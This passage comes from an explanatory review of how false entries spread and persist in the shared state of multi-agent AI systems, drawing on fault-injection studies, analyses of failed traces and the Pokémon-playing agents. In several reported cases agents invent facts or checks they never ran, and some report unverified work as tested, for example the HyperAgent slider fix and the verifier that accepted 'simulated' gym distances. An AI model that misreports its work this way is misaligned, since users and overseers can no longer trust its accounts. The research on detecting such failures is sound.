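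*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated mining settlement in which an append-only ledger checked every attempted action against the true state of the simulated world. The researchers gave the agents a false report from a source that some of them trusted. The trusting agents wasted about 900 actions per run on it, and the ledger rejected all 5,455 of the resulting attempts. The ledger stayed correct, but the rejections did not correct the agents' beliefs, and they kept trying. An ordinary budget file has no true state to check entries against, so the store would have accepted the false figure at the first attempt.

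## Errors injected into a shared workspace: 614 paired runs

Version checks, locks and logs don't catch a misread invoice, so one way to learn how such an error affects later steps is to plant one and compare the run with a clean run. Engineers call this fault injection. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) did this with a team of agents that share one workspace and collected 614 pairs of runs.

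### The team and the planted errors

The 32 tasks come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take an assistant several steps to answer. Each task has at least one attached file, such as a spreadsheet, PDF, slide deck, image or recording. Separate agents handle tables, documents, images and audio. A computation agent runs code, a fact checker compares claims with the attached material, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

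The shared workspace is a blackboard where the agents post results such as an extracted table or a computed value. As in LbMAS, a language model reads the board and picks the next agent; here that model is called the coordinator. Unlike the agents in LbMAS, these agents have tools for parsing files, running code and searching the web.

Mazhar and colleagues damaged what the agents extracted from the attached files rather than the files themselves, because they consider extraction errors more common than damaged source files. In the supplier example, this corresponds to a correct quote whose price is recorded wrongly in the shared state. In tables they swapped columns, corrupted labels, duplicated rows, put symbols into numeric cells or changed the unit of a figure. In documents they changed numbers, removed sections, shuffled paragraphs or imitated the misreadings of text-recognition software.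 They added blur, noise or a watermark to images, and added background noise to recordings or changed their speed. Much of the damaged material still looks normal, such as a table with two swapped columns, which is still a valid table.

The two runs in each pair used the same agent roles, prompts, tools, retry rules and random seeds. The experiment used GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B. The LLaMA model dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025, so newer models may respond differently to the same errors.

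### How far two runs drift apart

The log of each run is a trace, an ordered list of events such as "the coordinator picked the data analyst" or "the table parser ran and succeeded". To compare two traces, Mazhar and colleagues reduce each event to a signature. For a routing decision, the signature is the name of the chosen agent. For a tool call, it is the tool, the operation and whether the call succeeded. Signatures leave out wording, timestamps and the contents of parsed tables.

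The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives the normalised edit distance:

d = ED(S, S′) / max(|S|, |S′|)

Here S is the sequence of signatures from the clean run and S′ the sequence from the run with the planted error. The value is 0 if the sequences are identical and 1 if they share no signatures. The first divergence point is the earliest position at which the signatures differ when the two sequences are aligned with the fewest edits.

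Suppose the question is how much a company spent in March, and the attached file is a spreadsheet of orders. These two traces are constructed:

| Position | Clean run | Run with a damaged table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator picks data analyst | Coordinator picks data analyst |
| 2 | Table parser succeeds | Table parser succeeds |
| 3 | Coordinator picks synthesizer | Coordinator picks fact checker |
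| 4 | Synthesizer gives final answer | Python call succeeds |
| 5 | | Coordinator picks synthesizer |
| 6 | | Synthesizer gives final answer |

Inserting two events into the clean trace (the choice of the fact checker and the Python call) produces the other trace, so the edit distance is 2. The longer trace has six events, so d = 2/6, or about 0.33. The first divergence point is position 3. A row-by-row comparison would show differences from that position to the end.

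If the error swaps two columns and the data analyst adds up order numbers instead of prices, the total is wrong, but the coordinator still picks the same agents and the parser still succeeds. Every routing and tool event matches the clean run. The distance between the two runs measures changes in what the agents did, so it can stay near zero however wrong the workspace entries are.

To check how much language models vary from run to run without a planted error, Mazhar and colleagues repeated clean runs five times on 20 of the tasks. The median distance between repeats was 0 and the mean was 0.05, so large distances in the main experiment mostly reflect the planted errors.

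The position of the first divergence suggests the kind of damage. If agents can't read a file properly, the run tends to leave its normal path within the first tenth of the trace. A changed number can pass through extraction and alter the path only later, when an agent does arithmetic with it or checks it against a constraint. The divergence point therefore shows where behaviour changed, which may be long after the wrong value entered the workspace. Finding the entry responsible would mean working back through the record of which outputs each agent used.

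### Changed paths and changed answers

Each pair of runs falls into one of four groups, according to whether the error changed the path and whether it changed the answer.

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Path about the same | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Path changed | 40.3% | 39.9% |

Silent errors occurred in 15.3% of the runs, or about 94. In one example, Mazhar and colleagues put a watermark on an image of fractions, and the system left out some of the fractions it had listed in the clean run. The coordinator chose the same agents in the same order in both runs, and the agents made the same tool calls, so the omission could not be detected from the sequence of events.

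The 40.3% took a detour but returned to the clean run's answer. In one of these runs, stray symbols in some of a spreadsheet's numeric cells broke ordinary parsing and addition, which a plausible wrong price would not have done. The run left its normal path early and grew from three steps to nine as the agents ran Python repeatedly and made several fact-checking passes. (This run actually took place, but the paper also has an invented example about quarterly revenue that grows from three steps to nine.) Mazhar and colleagues note that cleaning the input first could have avoided much of this work.

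A monitor that looks only for unusual behaviour would do poorly on these runs. Almost exactly half of the runs that changed path still gave the clean run's answer. Of the runs whose path hardly changed, 77% gave a different answer, and these accounted for 28% of all changed answers. The 77% figure would be far lower in ordinary use, where most runs contain no planted error, but once a bad entry is in the workspace, a normal-looking trace is weak evidence that the answer is unaffected.

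When the path did change, the run most often used different agents and tools or used them in a different order (80.6% of these runs). In 37.4% the run took longer than its clean counterpart, and in 25.3% it stopped early. Some runs changed in more than one of these ways. Early stops were typical of audio tasks, where a failed transcription left the other agents with nothing to work on.

### What "recovery" and "correct" mean here

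The four shares pool all three models. Detours that returned to the clean run's answer made up 40.3% of runs overall, 48.6% with GPT-5-mini, 38.3% with Qwen and 35.4% with LLaMA. The figures for rerouting, longer runs, early stops and cost come from an analysis that focuses on GPT-5-mini.

Mazhar and colleagues call a detour a recovery if it ends with the same answer as the clean run, but they don't report how often the clean runs were right. If both runs give the same wrong answer, the pair still counts as a recovery. In principle, a planted error could also turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the pair would count as a corruption.

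Runs with silent errors used a median of 1.0 times the tokens of the clean run, since the agents did the same work on worse data. Runs that took a detour and recovered used 1.5 times as many tokens as the clean run. When both the path and the answer changed, runs either stopped early, using 0.71 times the clean run's tokens, or searched for longer, using 2.1 times. Mazhar and colleagues report that 16.3% of runs using more than twice the clean run's tokens produced correct answers, and that 76.2% of runs using less than 1.2 times the clean run's tokens produced incorrect ones.

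In that last comparison, "correct" probably means matching GAIA's reference answers, because the figures are hard to reconcile if it means matching the clean run. A quarter of the recovered detours cost more than 2.49 times the clean run, so about 10% of all runs were both expensive and in agreement with it. If those runs were at most 16.3% of the expensive ones, expensive runs would be at least 62% of the total. Another quarter of the detours cost less than 1.08 times the clean run, and the same calculation makes cheap runs at least 42% of the total, which brings the sum to over 100%. Using GPT-5-mini's own share of detours makes the mismatch larger. If the comparison does use GAIA's answers, many detours led back to an answer that was also wrong in the clean run, and 40.3% overstates how often the agents ended up right.

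On either definition, token use is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. A run may use few tokens because no agent had reason to doubt a bad number, or many because the agents found something odd and never resolved it. Runs with a watermarked image used a median of 2.1 times as many tokens as the clean run, yet only 7.0% ended with the clean run's answer. Runs with text-recognition errors used 1.4 times as many, and 21.7% of them recovered. A token cap would cut off some useful rechecking and wouldn't catch any of the silent errors.

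Some of the changed answers may also be due to chance. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in the memory of a single assistant that talks with a user over many sessions. For each injected error, the researchers also ran a version with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences of the same records. Of 267 answers that went wrong after an injected error, 209 became right again when the researchers restored the one missing or falsified fact, and 3 stayed wrong. The other 55, about a fifth, were chance changes or also occurred after the harmless edit, so the error did not cause them. The GAIA experiment had no harmless edit for comparison. Its fixed seeds and low-randomness settings should limit chance changes, but they could still account for some of the 15.3%.

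### Losing an entry and falsifying one

Most other tools for injecting faults into agent teams do not corrupt stored entries. AgentChaos interferes with the traffic between an agent and its model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs and found that 20.7% of the resulting failures gave no immediate signal. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can disturb messages, model calls and tool calls. Memory faults are planned but not yet supported.

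Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) come closer in *MAS-FIRE*. They altered prompts, agents' outputs and the routing of messages in three existing systems. One of these, MetaGPT, has a form of shared state. Its agents write software in sequence and post their work to a message pool that all of them can read. Jia and colleagues took the tasks that each system normally solves and measured how many it could still solve with a fault present.

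When essential information was removed from agents' outputs, MetaGPT still solved more than 90% of those tasks, because later agents could find the missing piece in the shared pool. Camel, whose two agents pass information back and forth without a pool, solved about 67%. Part of that gap may come from the tasks, since MetaGPT wrote short programs and Camel shopped in a simulated web store.

The pool helped much less against invented facts. When the agents' outputs contained plausible falsehoods, MetaGPT kept 45% of its tasks on GPT-5 and 23% on DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model. GPT-5 did better because it compared what it received with the original task description. An agent has a reason to search the pool for a figure it lacks, but usually not for one it already has, even if the correct figure is only a few messages earlier.

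The stronger model lost its advantage when the fault was an instruction. In another system, Table-Critic, a judge agent normally checks another agent's answers about tables. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust that agent unconditionally, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. The system kept 71% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, which followed the instruction and let the errors pass. A standing note in a shared workspace saying that a file "is verified, no need to check" could plausibly have a similar effect, though the researchers did not test one.

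### False claims in a store that six agents share

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, followed false entries through a shared store and logged every read and write. Six agents work for six rounds. In each round an agent reads its assigned sources, retrieves what is already in the store and proposes new claims, and an admission policy decides which claims enter the store. A separate agent, the consumer, later answers a question using only the store.

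The researchers put the false statements into some of the agents' sources instead of writing them directly into the store. An agent that repeats one of these statements makes an honest error, and its claim looks like any other. All the facts are fictional, so no model can recognise a false one from its training. The experiment used three small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 100 runs per model under each main policy.

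With a policy that admitted everything, the store ended up with a false entry in 50 of the 100 runs with Claude and in 62 or 63 with each of the other models. These entries nearly always arrived in the first or second round. In the Qwen runs, a false entry was available at 263 of the consumer's reads, an average of 4.2 per affected run. An entry posted in the first round could be available for at most five reads.

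When the store held one false entry on a question and no true one, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. It declined to answer in all 1,551 tests where the policy had admitted no claims. The consumer could therefore say that it didn't know, but it had no reason to doubt a false entry when that was the only one.

A single true entry next to the false one gave the consumer a lot of protection. In 160 such tests, the consumer gave only the false value 15% of the time. In another 46 tests it named both values, which at least tells a reader that the value is in dispute. Claude mentioned the false value in 16% of its tests and Qwen in 60%. The protection weakened when three or more false entries accompanied a true one, and the consumer then gave only the false value in 42% of 24 tests. These results all come from one type of scenario, in which two agents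 receive conflicting evidence and an authoritative source settles the question two rounds later. They still support Hearsay-II's choice to leave rival entries on the blackboard, and they count against a cleaner or a confidence rule that keeps only one.

Llama's agents kept restating what they had read, and they posted 735 false claims, compared with 62 from Qwen's. Yet the consumer's exposure was almost the same, at 265 reads with Llama and 263 with Qwen, because one false entry is enough to mislead a reader and further copies in the same run add little. The copies would matter more for a repair, which has to find them all.

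Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the runs without letting the agents read the store, to see where the restatements came from. Claude's agents then proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. Three quarters of what these agents had posted was a response to the store. Almost none of it introduced a falsehood that wasn't already in the sources, though it did make existing falsehoods look better supported. That could matter under a policy that counts agreement, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

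### Which claims a filter lets in

Li and colleagues compared several ways of keeping false claims out. The most effective method accepted a claim only if its source was labelled as authoritative and nothing contradicted it. The consumer then gave a false answer in 6% to 9% of runs, compared with 32% to 47% when the store admitted everything. However, the method also rejected more than half of the true claims with every model. It also depends entirely on the label. When a reworded copy of a false claim carried the label of an official register, the consumer repeated it in 70% of runs.

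Another rule required two independent sources and counted near-identical texts as one source. It blocked every word-for-word copy, true or false, but admitted false claims in 72% of the runs in which the second source paraphrased the first.

The researchers then gave this rule a perfect record of which source had copied which, something no real system has. The rule no longer admitted paraphrases. But when two sources had reached the same false claim independently, it still admitted the claim 95% of the time, compared with 90% for true claims with the same kind of support. A system can use a claim's lineage to count its independent sources, but not to establish that they are right. Related faults cause the same difficulty when agents read the same stale quote.

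Removing duplicates also did little to prevent false answers. Li and colleagues added Mem0, a widely used memory layer that merges new entries into similar old ones. It merged 86% of the entries that Llama's agents posted, mostly by combining false claims with existing false entries. The consumer still gave false answers in 41% of runs, compared with 47% without merging.

### What short runs leave out about persistence

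None of the 1,695 false entries that got into the store in these tests was corrected. This result follows from the design, so it is not strong evidence that false entries persist. Agents could in principle contest, demote or replace an entry, but none of the policies tested ever withdrew one. The experiment ended at the sixth round, so it does not show how much longer the entries would have lasted. The GAIA runs also don't show how long a remaining error would have lasted, because each run ends once the answer is in and no later task reads the damaged table.

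The formula from the price example shows that short runs can hide large differences in how often errors are caught. Suppose a reader has a 1% chance per read of catching one kind of error and a 0.1% chance of catching another. After five reads, 95% of the first kind and 99.5% of the second remain, a difference that an experiment with 100 runs could easily miss. After 100 reads, 37% and 90% remain.

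Longer work also changes the process. Mazhar and colleagues expect that a longer trace would give errors more chances to accumulate and more chances to be corrected, so their percentages could rise or fall. A short GAIA task seldom lasts long enough for the harness to compact its history, and nobody builds on the result a week later.

Jiang and colleagues followed injected errors for longer, through every later merge and search until the end of a multi-session conversation. To check whether an error had persisted, they asked the model the original question again, using only the records descended from the damaged one. Tracking descent alone wasn't enough, because a later merge sometimes restores the correct fact. Early errors could survive to the final answer, where the assistant quoted them as evidence, and they did the most harm when no other record held the fact. This agrees with the effect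 of a competing correct entry in the six-agent store, although only one assistant used the memory here.

How long an error lasts may also depend on what it is about. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) put false facts and made-up preferences into models' prompts and tool settings and checked the effect over ten turns. An honest mistake in the same place would read the same to the model, though the paper treats this as a security problem. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini had dropped the false facts by the tenth turn, while two Qwen coding models kept them. The preferences were still at full strength after ten turns in every model tested. In a chain of four agents, the share of contaminated outputs grew from 40% at the first agent to 75% at the last.

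The persistence tests were small, with ten trials per condition for Llama, and they didn't involve a shared memory. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that models can check some notes against what they learned in training. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France can reject a note that names Lyon, but it hasn't learned which date format a customer likes.

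## Wrong plans and fact sheets in 95 failed multi-agent runs

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Nobody had planted the errors, so the researchers had to work backwards from each failure to find them. They had a language model read each trace in full and record where the harmful error entered, what carried it forward and whether anything along the way contradicted it.

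### The runs and the record of each one

Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed attempts at questions that require web searches, files or calculations. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection. In 59 of the 88 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of experts for the question. These runs last at most ten steps. The other 29 come from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with five agents, whose runs can last 130 steps. The remaining seven runs come from a second collection, MAD, and are too few to compare.

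Magentic-One keeps its shared state in two ledgers. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magentic-One* that an agent called the orchestrator first writes a task ledger, which contains a fact sheet and a plan. The fact sheet lists given or verified facts, facts to look up, facts to derive and educated guesses. According to *AgentX* (2025), a paper on agent workflows, all the agents receive the fact sheet and the plan. After each step, the orchestrator records in the second ledger whether the team is making progress and who should act next.

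When Fourney and colleagues replaced this orchestrator with one that only picks the next agent, performance on GAIA fell by 31%. The ledgers help, but a wrong entry in them reaches the whole team. Microsoft still documents an orchestrator of this kind, and its sample code prints the plan for a person to review.

For each run, the annotator filled in a record with 38 fields. The record starts from the origin, which is the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure. If a team misreads "12 dollars per box" as the price of one unit, the origin is the step where the misreading happens. The budget and the draft order that reuse the wrong price are hops, and the final answer with the wrong total is the symptom. An invoice with the right price counts as contrary evidence even if no agent mentions it.

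### Errors that entered early and stayed

In the Who&When runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later. The median gap between error and symptom was 18 steps in Magentic-One's runs and 5 in CaptainAgent's, and the longest was 126. As with the GAIA runs, these figures don't show how long the same entry would have lasted in a permanent memory.

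In 71 of the 95 runs, the first error was in the team's working knowledge, such as a plan, a fact sheet or a belief about the contents of a web page. In ten others, all from CaptainAgent, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task, so the agents answered the wrong question.

The most common error, in 40 runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25 runs an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check it had never performed. Some agents passed a tool an invented placeholder, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. In another ten runs, an agent misread or dropped something it had seen. The symptom appeared a median of 8.5 steps after a misread observation, compared with 5 steps after an invention.

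The wrong state made a median of five hops on its way to the failure. Agents kept and reused it in 74 runs. Typically, one agent formed a belief and sent it to another, which then acted on it with a tool. The number of hops is only a rough measure of how far the wrong state spread, because the record follows the path to the failure and may miss other steps that used the same entry.

Human experts had marked a "decisive" error in each Who&When run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The annotator did not see these labels. The origin it identified matched the experts' step in 40 of the 88 runs and came a median of three steps earlier in 37. In most of those 37, the plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption, and the step the experts marked only acted on it. A developer who fixed just that step would leave the wrong entry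 in place for the next agent that reads it.

### Contrary evidence that changed nothing

In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trace before the failure, and in 32 of these it was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had it in its input and never mentioned it. In 19 more, an agent acknowledged it but didn't change course. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

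In a trace from the coding system HyperAgent, which Wang and colleagues analysed separately, a planner ignored another agent's warning. The agent had tested a repair to a slider in a plotting program. The test opened a window that a person had to operate, so its only output was a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the problem was resolved, but added at the end that its output was "just an example". The planner thanked it for the test results, stated that the solution had been tested and ended the task.

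Contrary evidence worked much better in the store that six agents shared, where a single true entry usually kept the reader from giving only the false value. The true and false entries there were competing answers to the same question. In the failed runs, the evidence could be a remark in a long report or a detail on a web page, and an agent first had to connect it with its belief. The samples also differ, because a team that notices contrary evidence and corrects itself may well succeed, and its run would then be left out of a collection of failures.

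### A new plan from the old belief

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs. In 17 of them, the agent that had made the mistake or its orchestrator flagged it. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it.

The count is zero partly because the annotator recorded only errors that had carried through to the failure, and an error that the agents had fully removed would seldom qualify. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it.

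Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a counter that goes up when the team repeats itself or stops making progress. Once the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All agents then clear their contexts.

Suppose the ledger lists as a verified fact that a supplier's prices are on its wholesale page, when they are in a separate catalogue. The browsing agent searches the page, finds no prices and searches again. The orchestrator decides that the search terms were too narrow and plans a new search of the same page. The plan has changed, but the team is soon stuck again. Clearing the contexts can make matters worse, because if the browsing agent had seen a link to the catalogue, that link is lost unless the orchestrator copied it into the ledger.

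Making more plans doesn't help if they all depend on the same false belief, just as adding readers doesn't help if none of them can see a mistake. The orchestrator would have to recheck the beliefs that the failed plans shared.

Restoring a checkpoint has a similar weakness. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored run would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to shared state outside the restored agent. Checkpoints also don't indicate when they should be used, which probably explains why the annotator listed them in only one run when asked which controls would have both detected the error and reached it.

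Changes an agent makes outside its own memory also survive a restore. In an example from outside the sample, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", wrote "Hi Alex" to a different colleague, and reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Wang and colleagues, who give this example, point out that restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed.

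### Controls that might have caught the errors

For each run, the annotator chose the most direct control and listed every control that could have detected the error and reached the affected state. The table shows the six controls most often chosen as the most direct, with the number of runs out of 95 for each.

| Control | Most direct | Could have reached the error |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance on stored facts | 20 | 36 |
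| Task goal and limits fixed at the start | 17 | 64 |
| Beliefs rechecked against the environment | 17 | 41 |
| Rule for stalled runs | 14 | 38 |
| Independent judge | 11 | 70 |
| Tests | 8 | 20 |

Provenance comes first mainly because of the invented claims. Requiring a source for every claim before it enters the store would keep out the result of a search that never took place. It would do less to stop a claim based on a misread web page, because that claim has a real source.

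An independent judge could have caught the most errors if it had read the evidence that the working agent did not use. In the HyperAgent case, a judge would have found the message about fonts by opening the test output, but would have had no reason to object if it had seen only the planner's statement.

Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place, so the counts are judgements about what might have worked. They also leave out false alarms, such as the true claims that the strictest filter on the six-agent store rejected.

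### How reliable the annotation is

A separate instance of Anthropic's model Claude annotated each trace. Wang and colleagues report no systematic comparison with human annotators given the same instructions. Claude rated its own confidence as high for 38 runs, medium for 55 and low for 2.

The experts' labels offer some support, since the step Claude picked as the origin was within one step of theirs in 59% of the Who&When runs. But most of these runs are short, and in a run of nine steps a random guess would come that close about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report that the experts were at first unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, although they later discussed these cases until they agreed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) warns that surface cues can predict labels of this kind, so a model might match them without understanding the failure.

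Finding the exact step is hard for language models. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to name the step the experts had marked. The models were right in 12% to 28% of the Magentic-One runs and 29% to 47% of the CaptainAgent runs. Claude's task was somewhat different, but the origin steps it named are probably less reliable than broader findings, such as whether agents reused a wrong belief.

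A text search of the original files showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. More than half of the annotated Magentic-One runs ended this way. The team might have corrected its mistake if the run had continued, so the measured persistence in these runs partly reflects when the filter stopped it.

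The sample also makes correction look rarer than it is, because it contains only failures and follows only errors that contributed to them. Qi and colleagues had people mark every error in 50 failed runs from Who&When and a similar collection, for a total of 381 errors. Excluding the one critical error in each run, agents repaired 62% of the errors, and 31% lasted until the end. The remaining 7% went unrepaired but did no harm, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used.

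Finally, the runs are old. The CaptainAgent teams used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was also Magentic-One's default. Newer models may make better use of contrary evidence.

### Coding agents that recovered

In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues studied 1,794 runs of coding agents, 1,184 of which failed. Each agent worked alone in a terminal, and the runs used seven models from 2025 in three harnesses. The agents' shared state was their working history and the files they created. Claude drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

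These errors also occurred early. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The first sign of trouble came at around step 16. In one run, a command that should have moved the agent into a project's folder failed without a message at step 2. The agent assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The problem surfaced only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

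In 58% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. The most common single cause, at 31%, was acting on an unverified assumption.

Errors were common in successful runs too, and the agent recovered from at least one in 71% of those runs. Visible error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. These last two percentages presumably count only runs that had a signal.

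That gap probably overstates the effect of responding to signals. Zhao and colleagues counted only responses made before recovery became impossible, and half of the failed runs had reached that point by about step 12. Many of the signals in failed runs came after that point, so responses to them didn't count.

Some agents recognised a problem but still failed because they misjudged its cause. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mostly kept repairing the wrong thing after recovery had become impossible, and these efforts took up 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. As in Magentic-One's replanning, the agents changed what they did without revising their explanation of what had gone wrong.

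Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could identify a failing run from its opening steps without knowing the outcome. Given only the task's name, it caught 18% of the cases in which recovery was already impossible. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 29%. When the agent's error was neglecting a stated requirement, the share rose from 3% to 22%. Even with the requirements, the model flagged fewer than one failure in ten while the agent could still recover.

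## False goals in the notes of agents playing Pokémon

An agent that plays a whole Pokémon game works for far longer than the coding agents Zhao and colleagues studied. It takes tens of thousands of steps, more than its context window can hold, so it depends on notes it writes for itself. In 2025, viewers could watch this for weeks on two public streams, Gemini Plays Pokémon and Claude Plays Pokémon.

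The player walks through towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and defeats eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge, before facing the champion. Every turn gives the agent new evidence, so it can check many of its notes by looking, but some false notes still lasted for days.

### Goals, summaries and helpers in the Gemini harness

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue on 28 March 2025. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the harness. On each turn, the model gets a screenshot and some facts the harness reads from the game's memory, and it answers with button presses. The harness keeps these actions in the context for 100 turns, then replaces them with a summary. Every 1,000 turns, it compresses the summaries again. Gemini also maintains a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus extra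 goals for purposes such as exploration and contingency planning.

A false statement in a summary can therefore stay in the context for up to 1,000 turns and then pass into the compressed version. If the model still treats the statement as true, it may repeat it in later summaries and in the list of goals.

The harness has three helper agents, each a separate instance of Gemini with its own prompt. One plans routes through mazes and another solves boulder-pushing puzzles. The third, Guidance Gemini, reads the main agent's context every 25 turns, criticises its play and tries to point out false statements. It also suggests what to do next, according to Zhang's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). Its advice comes from the model's training, not from a real guide, and Zhang warns that it is often wrong.

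The harness writes the map itself. It adds each tile once Gemini has explored it and takes the tile's type from the game's memory, so Gemini can't introduce mistakes into the map.

### The Tea that Pokémon Blue doesn't have

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model became convinced at several points that it needed the Tea, and it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

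The report calls an especially bad form of such fixation "context poisoning". Misinformation about the game fills many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary, and the model then pursues impossible or irrelevant aims. Undoing the damage can take a very long time. Despite the name, no attacker is involved. In one example, Gemini aimed to make a guard move by walking into a house and coming out again. The report traces some of these fixations to the goals and some to Guidance Gemini.

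It doesn't state whether the Tea was ever on the list of goals. The aim lasted for many hours, so it must have persisted through many summaries. Either it was kept in the notes, or the model kept producing it again from its training. In the second case, deleting the false goal would not have helped for long, because Gemini would have written it down again.

To address the source of the false goals, the prompt for Gemini's second run told the model to play like a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events and item locations. This seems to have worked in part, since Gemini avoided several mix-ups with other Pokémon games, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge at a few critical points.

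### Mt. Moon, cleared only in the notes

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, runs the Claude stream, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* Claude kept its notes in files that it could open, rewrite and delete, and a critic module reviewed its play.

The player has to cross a cave called Mt. Moon to reach Cerulean City. A player whose Pokémon all faint "blacks out" and wakes up at the last Pokémon Center visited. In one run, Claude blacked out in the cave, woke up at the center it had started from and concluded that it had come out on the far side. It added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its achieved goals. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that it also deleted all its notes on the cave.

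Claude then looked for a road to Cerulean City that didn't exist, and wandered back into Mt. Moon. Its notes listed the cave as already passed, so it assumed it had gone backwards and needed to get out. Another blackout seemed the quickest way out. Claude wrote a strategy file for this, gave it priority over its other notes and let its whole team faint at least eight times in a row. The critic, which was meant to catch such mistakes, insisted that Claude had already beaten Mt. Moon.

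Each time the note led Claude to black out on purpose, it woke up at the Pokémon Center, as it had expected. Claude believed that the center was beyond the cave, so it counted the blackout as a success and became more likely to repeat it.

Waking up there was no evidence at all. The odds that a note is true should change according to this rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result if the note is true) / P(result if the note is false)

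A player who blacks out wakes up at the last center visited, whichever side of the cave it is on. This has probability 1 whether the note is true or false, so a blackout should not change the odds that the note is true. If an agent instead doubles the odds after every blackout, eight blackouts turn even odds into 256 to 1. The missing road to Cerulean City was evidence against the note, but Claude assumed it just hadn't found the road yet.

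A loop like this also changes how likely a mistake is to persist. In the example of the wrong unit price, every reader had the same chance d of catching the mistake, so someone would eventually catch it. Suppose instead that d starts at 0.1 and halves after every read, because the note looks better confirmed each time. The chance that nobody ever catches the mistake is then about 81%.

The critic read the same notes as the agent it checked, just as the critic in LbMAS reads the same board as the agents it checks. This was a weakness, because a critic that saw the game but not the notes would have had less reason to agree that the cave was cleared.

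Claude eventually got through Mt. Moon in a little under three days. An earlier run, with less help from the harness and no blackout strategy, had taken a little over three days. The loop wasted a lot of effort, but nobody could have spotted it from the total time.

### From 813 hours to 406.5

Gemini finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. The second run began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours, exactly half as long. The newcomer prompt makes it tempting to credit cleaner notes, but a lot else had changed:

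- Zhang modified the harness throughout the first run and kept it fixed in the second.
- The second run used a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- The helper for boulder puzzles was available from the start of the second run. In the first, Zhang added it only after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in one cave and slowed down on the others.
- During the first run, Zhang told Gemini that it had to talk to one character twice to get a key.

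The first run was easier in one way, because in the second Gemini also went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon that is probably the hardest in the game.

Nobody has repeated a run with the same model and changed only the notes. The streams are good evidence that a false goal can sustain itself for hours or days, but they can't show how often this happens or how much time better notes would save.

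The model itself matters. Zhang later raced two models in Pokémon Crystal (*Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*). Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and finished the game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. This was a single race, and it didn't test note-keeping separately from other skills.

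### A winning run without the critic

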